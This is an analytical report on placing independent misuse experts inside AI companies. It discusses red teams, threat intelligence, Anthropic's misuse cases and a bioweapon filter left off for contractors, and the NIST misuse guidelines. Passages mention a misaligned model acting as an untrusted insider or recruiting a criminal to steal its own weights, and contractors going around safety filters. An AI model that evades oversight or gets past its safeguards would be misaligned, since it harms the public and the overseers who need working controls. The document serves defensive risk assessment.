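# Placing Independent Misuse Experts Inside AI and Technology Companies

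## What misuse experts see that builders miss

A general-purpose system, such as a large AI model, can serve many purposes its maker did not choose, and some people will use it to do harm. The companies that build these systems know this in general terms, and many employ staff to deal with it. But the people who know most about how fraudsters, stalkers, spies and terrorists work have often learned it outside these companies, in police units, shelters, intelligence services and university groups that study political violence. Placing misuse experts inside companies means bringing in that knowledge while a product can still change, on terms that leave the experts free to give unwelcome answers.

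A hypothetical company has built a service that uses a short recording of a person's voice to read any text aloud in that voice. Its designer is thinking of audiobook narrators and patients who are losing their speech. She worries about accents and delays. She also worries that someone will clone a celebrity's voice, so she makes every new user confirm that the speaker consents.

A fraud investigator looks at the same voice-cloning service and thinks of a phone call to somebody's grandmother. The clone only has to fool a frightened listener for a minute on a bad line, so he learns little from the designer's measurements of sound quality. He wants to know how fast the company can connect a bank's complaint to an account, and what the person behind the account will do the day after the company closes it.

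A domestic-abuse specialist thinks of an attacker who lives with the victim. He has years of recordings of her voice, and he may want to frighten her or cut her off from her friends rather than get money. The consent check works only if the speaker is free to refuse, and she may not be. Closing his account does not stop him from abusing her in other ways, because he still lives with her.

The designer did think of a misuse, but it was the one that someone in her position would think of. The general danger was also publicly known. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed speech synthesis for impersonation among the expected new attacks. But a warning that general doesn't specify who will carry out the attack, whom they will target, or what else they will have to work with.

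### Misuse, misalignment and accident

In misuse, a person or group deliberately uses a system to cause harm. In misalignment, a model pursues aims or behaviour its developer did not intend, even without a malicious user. In an accident, harm occurs that neither the user nor the model was trying to cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), makes similar distinctions according to which party, if any, has bad intent. Its example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system's help in attacking critical infrastructure. Its example of an accident, which it calls a "mistake", is an AI system that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance.

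Ordinary safety engineering does well against accidents because a hazard such as a transmission line doesn't adapt to its operator, so it stays roughly where the tests found it. A fraudster who loses an account can open another, change the story, move to a competitor's product, or switch from voice scams back to e-mail. A safeguard, meaning any measure that makes misuse harder, therefore has no fixed failure rate, and a rate measured in March applies only to the attackers active at that time.

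Misuse is the only one of the three problems that always involves a human opponent outside the company, with their own motives and friends, whom the developer cannot retrain or switch off. Misalignment can also involve an opponent who adapts. Shah and colleagues label the AI itself an adversary in such cases, and they recommend treating a possibly misaligned model as an untrusted insider. But skill at catching a deceptive model is no substitute for studying the people who misuse one. The two problems can also occur in the same incident. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

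Solving misalignment would not solve misuse, because a system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for bad users too, unless something else stops it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further in *Misalignment or misuse?*, arguing that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think other techniques in principle need not. Their argument is largely about future systems, but the more modest point doesn't depend on a forecast.

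### What the expertise consists of

Adversarial-use expertise is knowledge of how real attackers choose goals, obtain tools, adapt and fail. Motive comes first because it determines what the attacker counts as success. Levy and Schneier (2020) observe in *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* that security researchers tend to picture a standard set of attackers: data-hungry companies, thieves, government agencies, and hackers out for amusement. That set leaves out spouses, parents and friends, whose motives are mixed and sometimes include care. For example, a parent who tracks a teenager may use the same app as a man who tracks his wife.

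Attackers acquire and improvise with what is within reach. The intimate attackers whom Levy and Schneier describe seldom need technical skill, because they already know the password or the answer to the security question, or share the family phone plan. If they want a dedicated tool, they can repurpose an app made for tracking children or employees. An expert in such cases looks at a harmless feature and asks what it adds to the access and tools the attacker already has.

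Misuse experts also know which methods have failed, and this knowledge is easier to overlook. Violent groups have tried many tools and dropped most of the ideas that alarm outsiders. Someone who has studied only successful attacks will overrate the threat from every new tool. A good adviser also tells a company which threats it can stop worrying about.

No single profession has all this knowledge. Jonathan Lusthaus, an Oxford sociologist, spent seven years on fieldwork in some 20 countries and interviewed almost 250 people from law enforcement, the private sector and the ranks of former cybercriminals. According to the summary in USENIX's *Enigma 2019 Conference Program* (2019), he found that cybercrime has a strong offline and local side, and that in a number of cases the offenders know one another in person. A threat model is a written account of who might do what harm, by what steps, and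 what would stop them. If it starts by assuming an anonymous stranger at a keyboard, it will be wrong in those cases.

Victims and the people who help them also know how technology is misused. Levy and Schneier cite a survey of US domestic violence shelters in which 85% had worked with survivors whose abusers stalked them by GPS. *Create an environment that protects women, rather than selling anxiety!* (2026), a study of young women living alone in China, draws on earlier research to argue that threat models should start from lived experience. These models should record how people already cope and what keeps them from getting help, and should assign duties to platforms and vendors instead of leaving users to manage on their own, as is usual.

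### Why builders overlook hostile uses

The best-known explanation is that builders and misuse experts have different habits of thought. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalls opening a toy ant farm and finding a card in place of the ants. The buyer writes an address on the card, and the company mails a tube of live ants there. His friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post, but Schneier was struck that the company would send them to anyone whose address he wrote down. He argues that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He suspects that the security habit is much harder to teach than any technical subject.

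Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. One pointed out that an engineer may prefer a bolt that snaps under stress to one that outlasts the expensive casting around it. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, replied, rightly it seems, that engineers mostly study unintelligent failure, such as floods and lightning, while security people study failure that somebody causes deliberately. He added that unintelligent failure is often far more common, which matters when budgets are short. The blog post *Security is Mathematics* objected instead that the mindset is not unique to security people and that universities have taught it for centuries.

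The security mindset is not enough, whoever is right about teaching it. Levy and Schneier report a review of 40 academic analyses of smart-home security. The analyses covered 29 kinds of threat actor, meaning a person, group or state that may misuse a system, and 100 kinds of threat. Domestic abusers almost never appeared. The researchers were deliberately thinking about attackers, but they did not know this kind of attacker well. The review covers only one field, and academics are not product teams, but it is the strongest evidence here that being good at imagining failures does not produce knowledge of particular attackers.

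Kunst, a guest in Marketplace's *How to imagine the worst possible use of your product* (2021), raised the same worry with the makers of the messaging service Slack. She thought Slack's team was relatively diverse, but asked whether the people doing its worst-case planning understood the specific threats. She compared this to sunburn. As a Black woman, she had never quite believed that her friends' sunburns hurt, and when she got her first in her early twenties, she thought someone had poisoned her.

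A second explanation is that companies test for the wrong thing. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, called the missing test "abusability testing". His security conference talk *Abusability Testing* (Soltani, 2019) discussed how people might use a technology for harm. According to SoS-VO's summary in *Security Isn't Enough. Silicon Valley Needs 'Abusability' Testing*, he demanded that companies pay as much attention to the abusability of their products as to their security. His concept is wider than misuse because it includes inadvertent abuse.

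Security testing can miss abuse because often nothing breaks. *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn, defines abuse as the "technically correct use" of a product to cause harm. The Russian operatives who posed as Americans on Facebook in 2016 opened accounts, formed groups and bought advertisements, all things Facebook had designed its product to allow. Alex Stamos, then the company's chief security officer, blames optimism. He thinks most communication platforms are built on the assumption that people are good and will use the product as its designers imagined.

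In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin, a professor of international security at American University, starts with violent groups and asks which technologies they adopt. She argues that this depends on access. A small elite controls the technology in a closed technological revolution, like that of nuclear weapons, while in an open one anybody can buy it, pass it on and invent new uses for it. According to Matthew Ormsbee's review for Air University Press, she singles out open technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple, easy to carry and conceal, and no longer cutting-edge.

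Cronin's leading case is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel meant for industry. Anarchists and nationalists adopted it before armies did, because armies wanted long-range artillery and found dynamite too unstable for that. Nobel's patents did not stop it from spreading, and as many as 125 varieties appeared. Governments hesitated to regulate it because railways and mines wanted it. Bombings followed in 52 countries. Several rival explosives never caught on in the same way. If Cronin is right, a company that guards only its most advanced feature may overlook the one most likely to be misused.

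The reviewers in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) mostly admired Cronin's book, but some of their objections affect how useful it is to a company. Deborah Avant notes that low cost, ease of use and multiple uses, which are on Cronin's list, also make a technology good for everyone else. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the list as a filter, because nearly every successful consumer product would fail it. Avant also thinks the book neglects malevolent states. Cronin replies that her subject is non-state violence, which is fair for a book, but a company with spies among its users cannot exclude states so easily. Jennifer Spindel asks why some violent messages inspire movements while others stay obscure, a political question that a list of product features cannot answer.

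Ormsbee's objection is sharper. Cronin's two main cases, dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle, were lethal from the start, and he calls it a significant leap to reason from them to social media and 3D printing. When Avant questioned her choice of cases, Cronin answered that she had deliberately picked two standout technologies and had also examined explosives that failed to spread. That helps with Avant's concern about selection but not with Ormsbee's objection, and the theory looks weak as a way of predicting which AI product will attract terrorists. It remains useful as a reminder that attackers often prefer technology they can easily get to technology that works better.

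Spindel adds that some builders have an advantage in spotting misuse because they can collect information on how their products are used. Nobel collected no information on who bombed with dynamite, whereas drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent their location back to it at every launch. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers is much closer to DJI's position than to Nobel's, so it has less excuse for not looking for misuse.

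### Red teams and their neighbours

Several kinds of work deal with hostile use, and their names are easy to confuse. A red team is a group assigned to attack a system or plan to find its weaknesses. Threat intelligence investigates actual attackers and what they do with a product, so it starts from real cases rather than a red team's guesses about what attackers might do. Trust and safety is the company function that writes and enforces the rules against abuse. Evaluation measures what a system can do. Shah and colleagues use it to decide whether safeguards are necessary, and use red teaming to judge whether those safeguards are sufficient. In an audit, someone with access to restricted information checks whether the company's claims are true.

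Red teaming is the oldest of these ideas that AI developers have borrowed from other fields. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it from a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, through Cold War simulations to computer security. They describe it as a way of questioning a plan, best begun before anything was built, and complain that AI developers have reduced it to a search for flaws in finished models. On the voice-cloning service, such a search might well find a way to clone a celebrity's voice, but it would be unlikely to uncover the case of the husband.

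AI developers were prompted to adopt red teams. The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues grew out of an Oxford workshop on malicious uses, which it defined loosely as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It asked the field to explore red teaming, among other practices from computer security, and separately to bring a wider range of domain experts into the discussion. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) went further, recommending that organisations developing AI run red team exercises and share their methods. It treated third-party auditing as a separate mechanism and recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund it.

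Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) reported in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that a growing number of developers were using red teams, mostly within large industry and government laboratories. They warned that experts may lack the incentive to address harms from their own organisations. They suggested that an independent third party could do the red teaming, but the reason they gave there was antitrust law, which can make cooperation between competitors risky, rather than this lack of incentive. Elsewhere, the paper discusses protection for people who raise concerns, both auditors and whistleblowers at AI developers.

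### Inside, and independent

Whether an adviser is inside a company and whether the adviser is independent of it are separate questions. An inside adviser can see a product before release and knows which engineer to ask about it. An independent adviser is an expert whose pay, career and right to speak do not depend on pleasing the company. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team apart from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two do not share blind spots, and they would accept either a separate internal team or outside partners. Either arrangement may well prevent shared blind spots, but neither settles whether the red team can displease the company without risking their pay or careers.

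Stamos was a senior insider at Facebook, and his honesty embarrassed the people he worked for. In September 2017 he told the audit committee of the company's board that his team had probably not found all the Russian activity on the platform. By his own account, Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, berated him the next day in front of more than twenty colleagues and said he had betrayed her and Mark Zuckerberg.

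Using an outside expert does not by itself change this. A consultant who visits for two weeks and hopes for another contract has less access than Stamos had and may not have more freedom. A tenured professor who learns about the product from newspapers has plenty of freedom but little access. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access meant to approach an employee's. This arrangement is an attempt to combine access and freedom, and how far it succeeds depends on who pays the evaluator and what the contract lets them publish.

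## What in-house red teams and trust-and-safety staff already cover

A company that hires a stalking expert before asking its own staff about stalking may pay for advice it already has. It can also wrongly assume that somebody covers stalking because several teams have "abuse" in their job descriptions.

A company can check what its teams already cover by picking a single attack and asking each team what it would do. A voice-cloning company could start with a husband who uses years of recordings to clone his wife's voice. It would ask the product's testers whether they have ever tried the service from his position, and the investigators whether they have seen an account like his. It would ask the people who close accounts which rule they would apply and what they would do about the clips he has already made. If every team says the case belongs to another team, the company has found a gap.

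### Rules and enforcement at Facebook

Social media companies needed this kind of staff before AI developers did. *Crossroads*, a February 2019 essay by Fishman, describes how Facebook dealt with terrorist groups while he led that work. Facebook had put an expert on such groups in charge. Fishman had been director of research at the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point and had written a book on the Islamic State.

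Facebook's policy team wrote the rules and detailed instructions for applying them, but took part in few removals. Software and more than 15,000 reviewers handled most of them, and 200 of those reviewers specialised in terrorist groups and other dangerous organisations. In the first nine months of 2018, Facebook acted on 14.3 million posts and other items that it linked to al-Qaeda, the Islamic State or their allies. Only 41,000 of these, about 0.3%, came from reports from outside the company.

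Fishman takes these figures as evidence that a company's voluntary work matters more than anything regulators are likely to require. They do show that user reports are a poor way to find propaganda. Users often report posts they merely dislike, and in a closed group of sympathisers nobody reports anything. But the figures don't show how much Facebook missed, because it could count only what it had found. Fishman makes a similar complaint about outside researchers, who see only the content that remains after a platform has removed the rest.

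Enforcement also requires expertise, starting with deciding who counts as a terrorist. Fishman notes that international lists are slow to change and omit many local groups, while some governments list peaceful opponents. A company that draws up its own list has to do extensive research. It must then decide how many violations should lead it to close a user's account, when to tell the police, and whether to allow appeals, which may mean corresponding with a terrorist group.

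In-house specialists work beside engineers, so they can explain misuse in terms of product functions every day, which a visiting professor will find hard to match. Fishman thought that counterterrorism experts often gave companies poor advice because they understood violent groups but not how a technology company makes decisions. Engineers work on secure communication rather than features for "attack planning", so he described what terrorists do online in terms of ordinary product functions, such as hosting content, building an audience and moving money.

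### A product red team at Microsoft

Microsoft officially established its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team runs an operation.

The red team starts with a harm the product might lead to and works backwards to how someone could cause it. It chooses the harm by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model with basic knowledge of chemistry may not need to be tested for weapons risks. A language model is riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

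Next, the team decides whom to imitate, which may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. The testers then attack both the model and the whole product, by hand and with software that generates and scores many attempts. They try simple methods first because real attackers tend to use them. Finally, they record the weakness they exploited and its likely effect.

Microsoft asks the red team only to identify risks and gives the product teams the resources to fix them. They may go through several rounds of attack and repair, as they did with Microsoft's Phi-3 language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies but report a fix in only one, which concerned an out-of-date video component, so their paper is better evidence of how a red team finds problems than of what happens to those problems afterwards.

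In another case, the team studied scams by connecting a language model to speech software. It showed that the combination could hold a persuasive spoken conversation with a victim, with no human caller. But someone who knows fraudsters would need to judge whether working fraudsters would want such a system, given the tools and call centres they already have.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that automated scoring works well enough for hate speech but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several operations, they asked specialists to assess answers that the team could not judge. This is sensible, but it brings the specialists in late, after the testers have chosen the questions.

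The team went further in its work on chatbots and people in distress, bringing in experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to help write guidelines for testers, including which scenarios to try. A domestic-abuse specialist could do the same for the voice-cloning company, so that its testers would have the case of the husband on their list from the start.

### Investigators and catastrophic-risk staff

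Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has its own threat-intelligence team. An investigation may begin when an automated filter blocks a request. The team looks for connected accounts and tries to work out who is behind them. It also estimates the uplift, meaning how much more those people could do with Claude than with other available tools. The company then closes the accounts, adjusts its safeguards and, where it thinks appropriate, informs the authorities and other AI developers.

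In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Most cases are presumably less dramatic. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse after automated safeguards and investigators identified them.

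Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance, conventional weapons and biology. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a representative sample of ordinary misuse.

One of the fraud cases is a useful comparison with Microsoft's scam test. A China-based studio used Claude to run personas on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and nobody could have detected the fraud by reading a single conversation.

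Microsoft's testers had built a scam that needed no people to run it. The studio, which was running a different kind of scam, hired roughly one person for every three AI personas to make video calls and convince users that their matches were real. A red team might have thought of that, but the investigators could see it in what the studio had done.

The studio also used other developers' models for images and short replies, so Anthropic could see only part of the operation. It passed its findings to the companies concerned. OpenAI and Google also watch for hostile use. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has been calling attention since early 2025 to rivals covertly copying its models' abilities, and Google published a tracker of the same activity in 2026. All such teams can investigate only past activity on their own company's service, and only if the company kept a record of it.

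A catastrophic-risk team tries to find out what a model could be used to do before anyone does it. Anthropic calls its version the Frontier Red Team. Anthropic found that Claude's scores had risen on a virology troubleshooting test designed by SecureBio, and that AI models in some cases outperformed specialists on questions from the specialists' own fields. It added that a quiz is not enough to assess the risk, which also requires tests with real people in conditions close to the actual threat. An in-house team can run such a test but needs someone who knows what the actual threat looks like.

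In evaluations, Anthropic's 2025 models fell well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology. By September 2026, Anthropic could no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it had launched the most capable ones with stronger restrictions. It also acknowledged that an evaluation can show what a model is able to do without showing that anyone would use it to develop a weapon, and it turned to its investigators for evidence on that question.

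### Five biology cases

All five biology cases in the September report involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. One group wanted help with a grant application about the chikungunya virus. A researcher elsewhere spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited this researcher to the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude draft a full grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. In the other two cases, researchers used Claude to design molecules based on venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes.

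Anthropic designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential. It let the venom and toxin work through by design, because the people doing that work were experts and the compounds were new.

Intent was hard to judge because the science was dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Knowledge of how a virus causes disease can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. In *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, Leong (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, stressed that people rarely ask a model outright to build a bioweapon. A skilled attacker will ask for something that looks like medicine.

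The scientist may also be sincere. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. Even an investigator who knew everything such a researcher believed and intended would have found nothing wrong.

An institution's name is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

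The chikungunya application shows how many kinds of knowledge a single decision can require. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help writing the application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, and they were interested in how the virus spreads and evades the immune system. The filter worked as intended, but the company still had to decide whether it had inconvenienced a scientist or found something the authorities should know about.

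A virologist could say whether the proposed experiments suited their stated aim and whether safer ones would answer the same question. Mosquitoes carry chikungunya, which causes severe pain and fever that can last for weeks or months. Because the virus circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. But similar research could lead to better vaccines and treatments.

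The virologist probably couldn't have settled the matter alone. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Armies also do ordinary medical research, so someone who knew the country's institutions had to judge how much the location mattered. An expert on sanctions evasion might have ignored the biology at first and asked how the request had reached Anthropic. It normally would have come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, hid their locations, and sent requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model.

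Anthropic closed the accounts and shared its findings with the authorities and the other AI developers affected, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic later saw that the research had advanced and that the scientists now described their changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. This may have been a euphemism, or it may have been accurate, since weakening a virus is a common step towards a vaccine. Only someone with the right training and the full documents could tell which.

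Outsiders can't check how well Anthropic judged these cases, because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It said that identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the names partly because it was unsure of the researchers' aims. These are good reasons for secrecy, but only Anthropic can judge its decisions unless it shows the files to an independent adviser.

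In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the researchers for using Claude from regions it does not serve, so it could close their accounts without deciding what the work was for. Anthropic would have had to make that harder decision if the same project had come from a country it serves.

Anthropic has concluded that a filter alone cannot identify intent in such technical work, and it now thinks the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which require someone to decide whom to trust. Anthropic has already consulted internal and external experts on rewriting its biology filter's rules to block fewer harmless requests. Judging a particular laboratory is a different task from writing a general rule, so a company should not assume that the same experts can do it.

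### Eleven months without a filter

In its *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had left its biological-weapons filters off for a large group of people. It first released models with these filters in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers.

About 50,000 contractors had access to Anthropic's models with the bioweapon filters off, and they produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A software flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of the vendors' checks could not have kept out a would-be weapons maker.

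Once Anthropic knew of the gap, it had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-team exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-team conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

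This is fairly reassuring, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk of real harm. But the result depends heavily on the model's search. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading a sample of the conversations the model had cleared, where any misses would be. Anthropic also acknowledged that the discovery makes it more likely that other similar gaps exist.

The usual teams could have missed this problem. A product red team that tests what customers use would have found the filters working. The investigators had no logs of the contractors' conversations. A virologist could have spent months improving the filter's accuracy without learning that 50,000 people had unfiltered access.

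Greater skill at defeating filters was not what was missing either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reads the company's evidence as showing that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is much better at finding ways through the filters than Anthropic's other sources. But testers who look for ways through the filters learn little about a route where the filters don't run. Thezvi guesses that a person who claims to have beaten the filters may simply have gone around them.

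An insider-threat specialist, someone who has investigated spies or thieves on a company's own payroll, is the reviewer most likely to have caught the gap. The specialist would first have asked who had unusual access, who had checked those people, and which controls did not apply to them. Anthropic has since acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. The specialist would also have needed permission to inspect how the internal systems were configured, because the vendors' contracts would not have mentioned the flag.

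An engineer with no knowledge of criminals could have checked for unfiltered routes to the model by sending a harmless test request, designed to trigger the filter, through every route. A company should do this before it pays for misuse experts, but the engineer needs a complete list of routes. When Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, it had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, so a test based on that report would have skipped them. A reviewer who may look only where the company already sees a risk will miss the same things.

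A few contractors were also behind a separate breach, in which they exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models beyond their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which ran without the biological filters for roughly two weeks of the breach. Anthropic found out only through an outside tip in April 2026, and contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

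### Taking stock

A company can summarize its own review in a page or two, with an entry for each unit. It should ask for recent examples of each unit's work, because a charter may describe what the unit's founders hoped it would do rather than what it does. Four questions cover most of what an outside adviser would need to know.

1. Which threats does the unit cover? The answer should name attackers and victims. "Fraud" might mean stolen cards, and it might mean a cloned voice on the phone to somebody's grandmother. An omission by one unit may not be a gap in the company. Thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threat models, for example, but the company's investigators spend much of their time on them.

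2. At what stage of development does it look? A product red team may arrive when the design is finished, and investigators need users before they have anything to investigate. The entry should also cover use by employees and contractors, who may get a model before the public does. Anthropic reviews models before wide internal use, but thezvi reports that this review is much shorter than the later one and consists mostly of discussions among the main people involved.

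3. Who hears the findings? At Microsoft the product teams must hear them, because they make the repairs. A company should also record whether findings reach anyone who does not depend on the launch. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to elect the company's board, must receive regular briefings and may request an outside review of the risk reports.

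4. Who can delay a release? The entry should give a person's name and the last occasion on which that person did so. If the company relies on a threshold instead, it should record who can change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web reports that it now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and that Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

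## Deciding which threats need outside experts

A company that reviews its teams will probably find more gaps than it can fill with outside experts, and a label such as "fraud" or "bioweapons" is too broad to determine whom to hire. *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's response to draft US guidelines, argues that asking only whether a model increases the risk of "bioweapons planning" is ambiguous and likely to leave things out. A virologist, a customs investigator and a historian of terrorism would each interpret the question differently.

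### Plausibility, performance and observed use

In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI break down the question of how likely someone is to use an AI system (X) for a malicious purpose (Y). Researchers can look for an answer at three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use (PPOu).

The product to assess is usually the one the company is about to release. Identifying how people might misuse it is harder. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts in different fields, studying how people misused earlier technology, working through existing lists of risks, noting what worries policymakers, and looking for weak points in high-risk systems. They call this Stage 0.

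Plausibility means that X can do Y even once. A red team works out which skills Y requires, decides what would count as success, and then tests X. The testers needn't produce anything harmful, because a system that can design harmless new chemicals may well be able to design harmful ones. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence than a success, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have brought out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, so that a near miss can count as plausible.

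Performance means how well a system does a given task, including how reliable it is, what it costs and how much it helps an attacker. Researchers can give the system a written test, run an experiment with people, or model the attacker's costs. In one experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often than the human ones, which suggests that someone could use AI to fake public opinion. Many such experiments would be unethical, and researchers can't give a new system to a real propaganda agency to see what happens.

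Observed use means that people are using X for Y. Investigators want to know who they are, what they do with it, and how often. Testers might worry that terrorists will ask a model to design a chemical weapon, and then find that terrorists are using it to choose the time and place of an ordinary attack. The evidence comes from company monitoring, journalists and other outside investigators, and incident databases. It is the most direct of the three, but it covers only the attackers who got caught, and they may differ from the rest.

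A company can use the stages to decide what kind of help it lacks. To test plausibility, it needs someone who knows the harmful task, working with someone skilled at getting results from models. To test performance, it needs someone who knows what attackers use today and what it costs them. For observed use, it needs an investigator, who may know little about AI.

### The American guidelines

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary guidelines for developers called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). The first objective, which has three steps, is to identify misuse risks before developing a model.

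First, the developer forecasts what the model will be able to do, mainly from evidence about similar models already in use. Next, it writes threat profiles, short threat models that also show which of the attacker's tasks the AI model could help with. Finally, it estimates how likely and how bad the harm would be for each profile.

The last step should reduce exaggerated estimates of threats. The institute wants developers to count only the risk that comes from the model's uplift. It also wants them to consider how many people want to cause the harm and what obstacles those people face, such as the difficulty of getting materials. For example, a model may help an attacker with two out of ten tasks but leave them stuck on the other eight.

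The institute acknowledges that a developer may lack the expertise to assess some risks, or access to that expertise, partly because governments and others closely guard information about chemical and biological weapons. It recommends using "real data, case studies, or expert opinions" to write threat profiles, so a developer could follow the recommendation without consulting an expert.

These guidelines are a second draft, and NIST does not appear to have finished them. Comments closed in March 2025. The institute has since changed its name twice, and NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* mentioned no final version in November 2026. The centre helped write new guidance in autumn 2026, but according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it covers AI agents that act without instruction. That guidance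 is about misalignment, so it doesn't replace a guide to misuse by people.

### Three threats to one product

A hypothetical company is about to release an AI agent that runs errands. The agent reads its customer's e-mail, remembers what it learns, fills in forms, makes phone calls and runs code. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) identifies four developments that could widen the misuse of assistants, all of which this product has: using outside tools, handling sound and images, better planning, and memory. The company's staff write up three worries as threat profiles.

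Criminal groups break into the networks of small firms and demand money. The agent could write code for them and work through many targets. It would help them only moderately, because they already have good tools. The barriers are the victims' security and the company's monitoring of accounts.

A relative or paid carer who manages an elderly person's affairs could use an AI agent to steal from that person. The agent could handle letters, forms and calls in the victim's name. This may help the thief a lot, because they previously had to do these things in person or on the phone. The main barrier to this kind of theft is that a bank clerk or a relative may notice something odd, and the agent might remove their chance to notice.

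A small group with some scientific training wants to start an epidemic. An AI agent could help it plan and organise the work. The company thinks the agent would help only a little, because the group would still need laboratory skills, equipment and suppliers willing to sell to it.

The company can compare the three using a method from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates a year's damage from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm each success does, first for attackers without AI and then for attackers with it. The table simplifies the method by letting the agent change only the chance of success, and its figures are fictitious.

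| Threat | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Success without the agent | Success with the agent | Loss per success | Added loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins | 200 | 50 | 2% | 3% | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Theft by carers | 2,000 | 1 | 20% | 30% | $20,000 | $4 million |
| A pathogen | 5 | 1 | 1 in a million | 1.2 in a million | $1 trillion | $1 million |

The added loss is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes, times the increase in the chance of success, times the loss from each success. For break-ins, that is 200 × 50 × 0.01 × $100,000, or $10 million.

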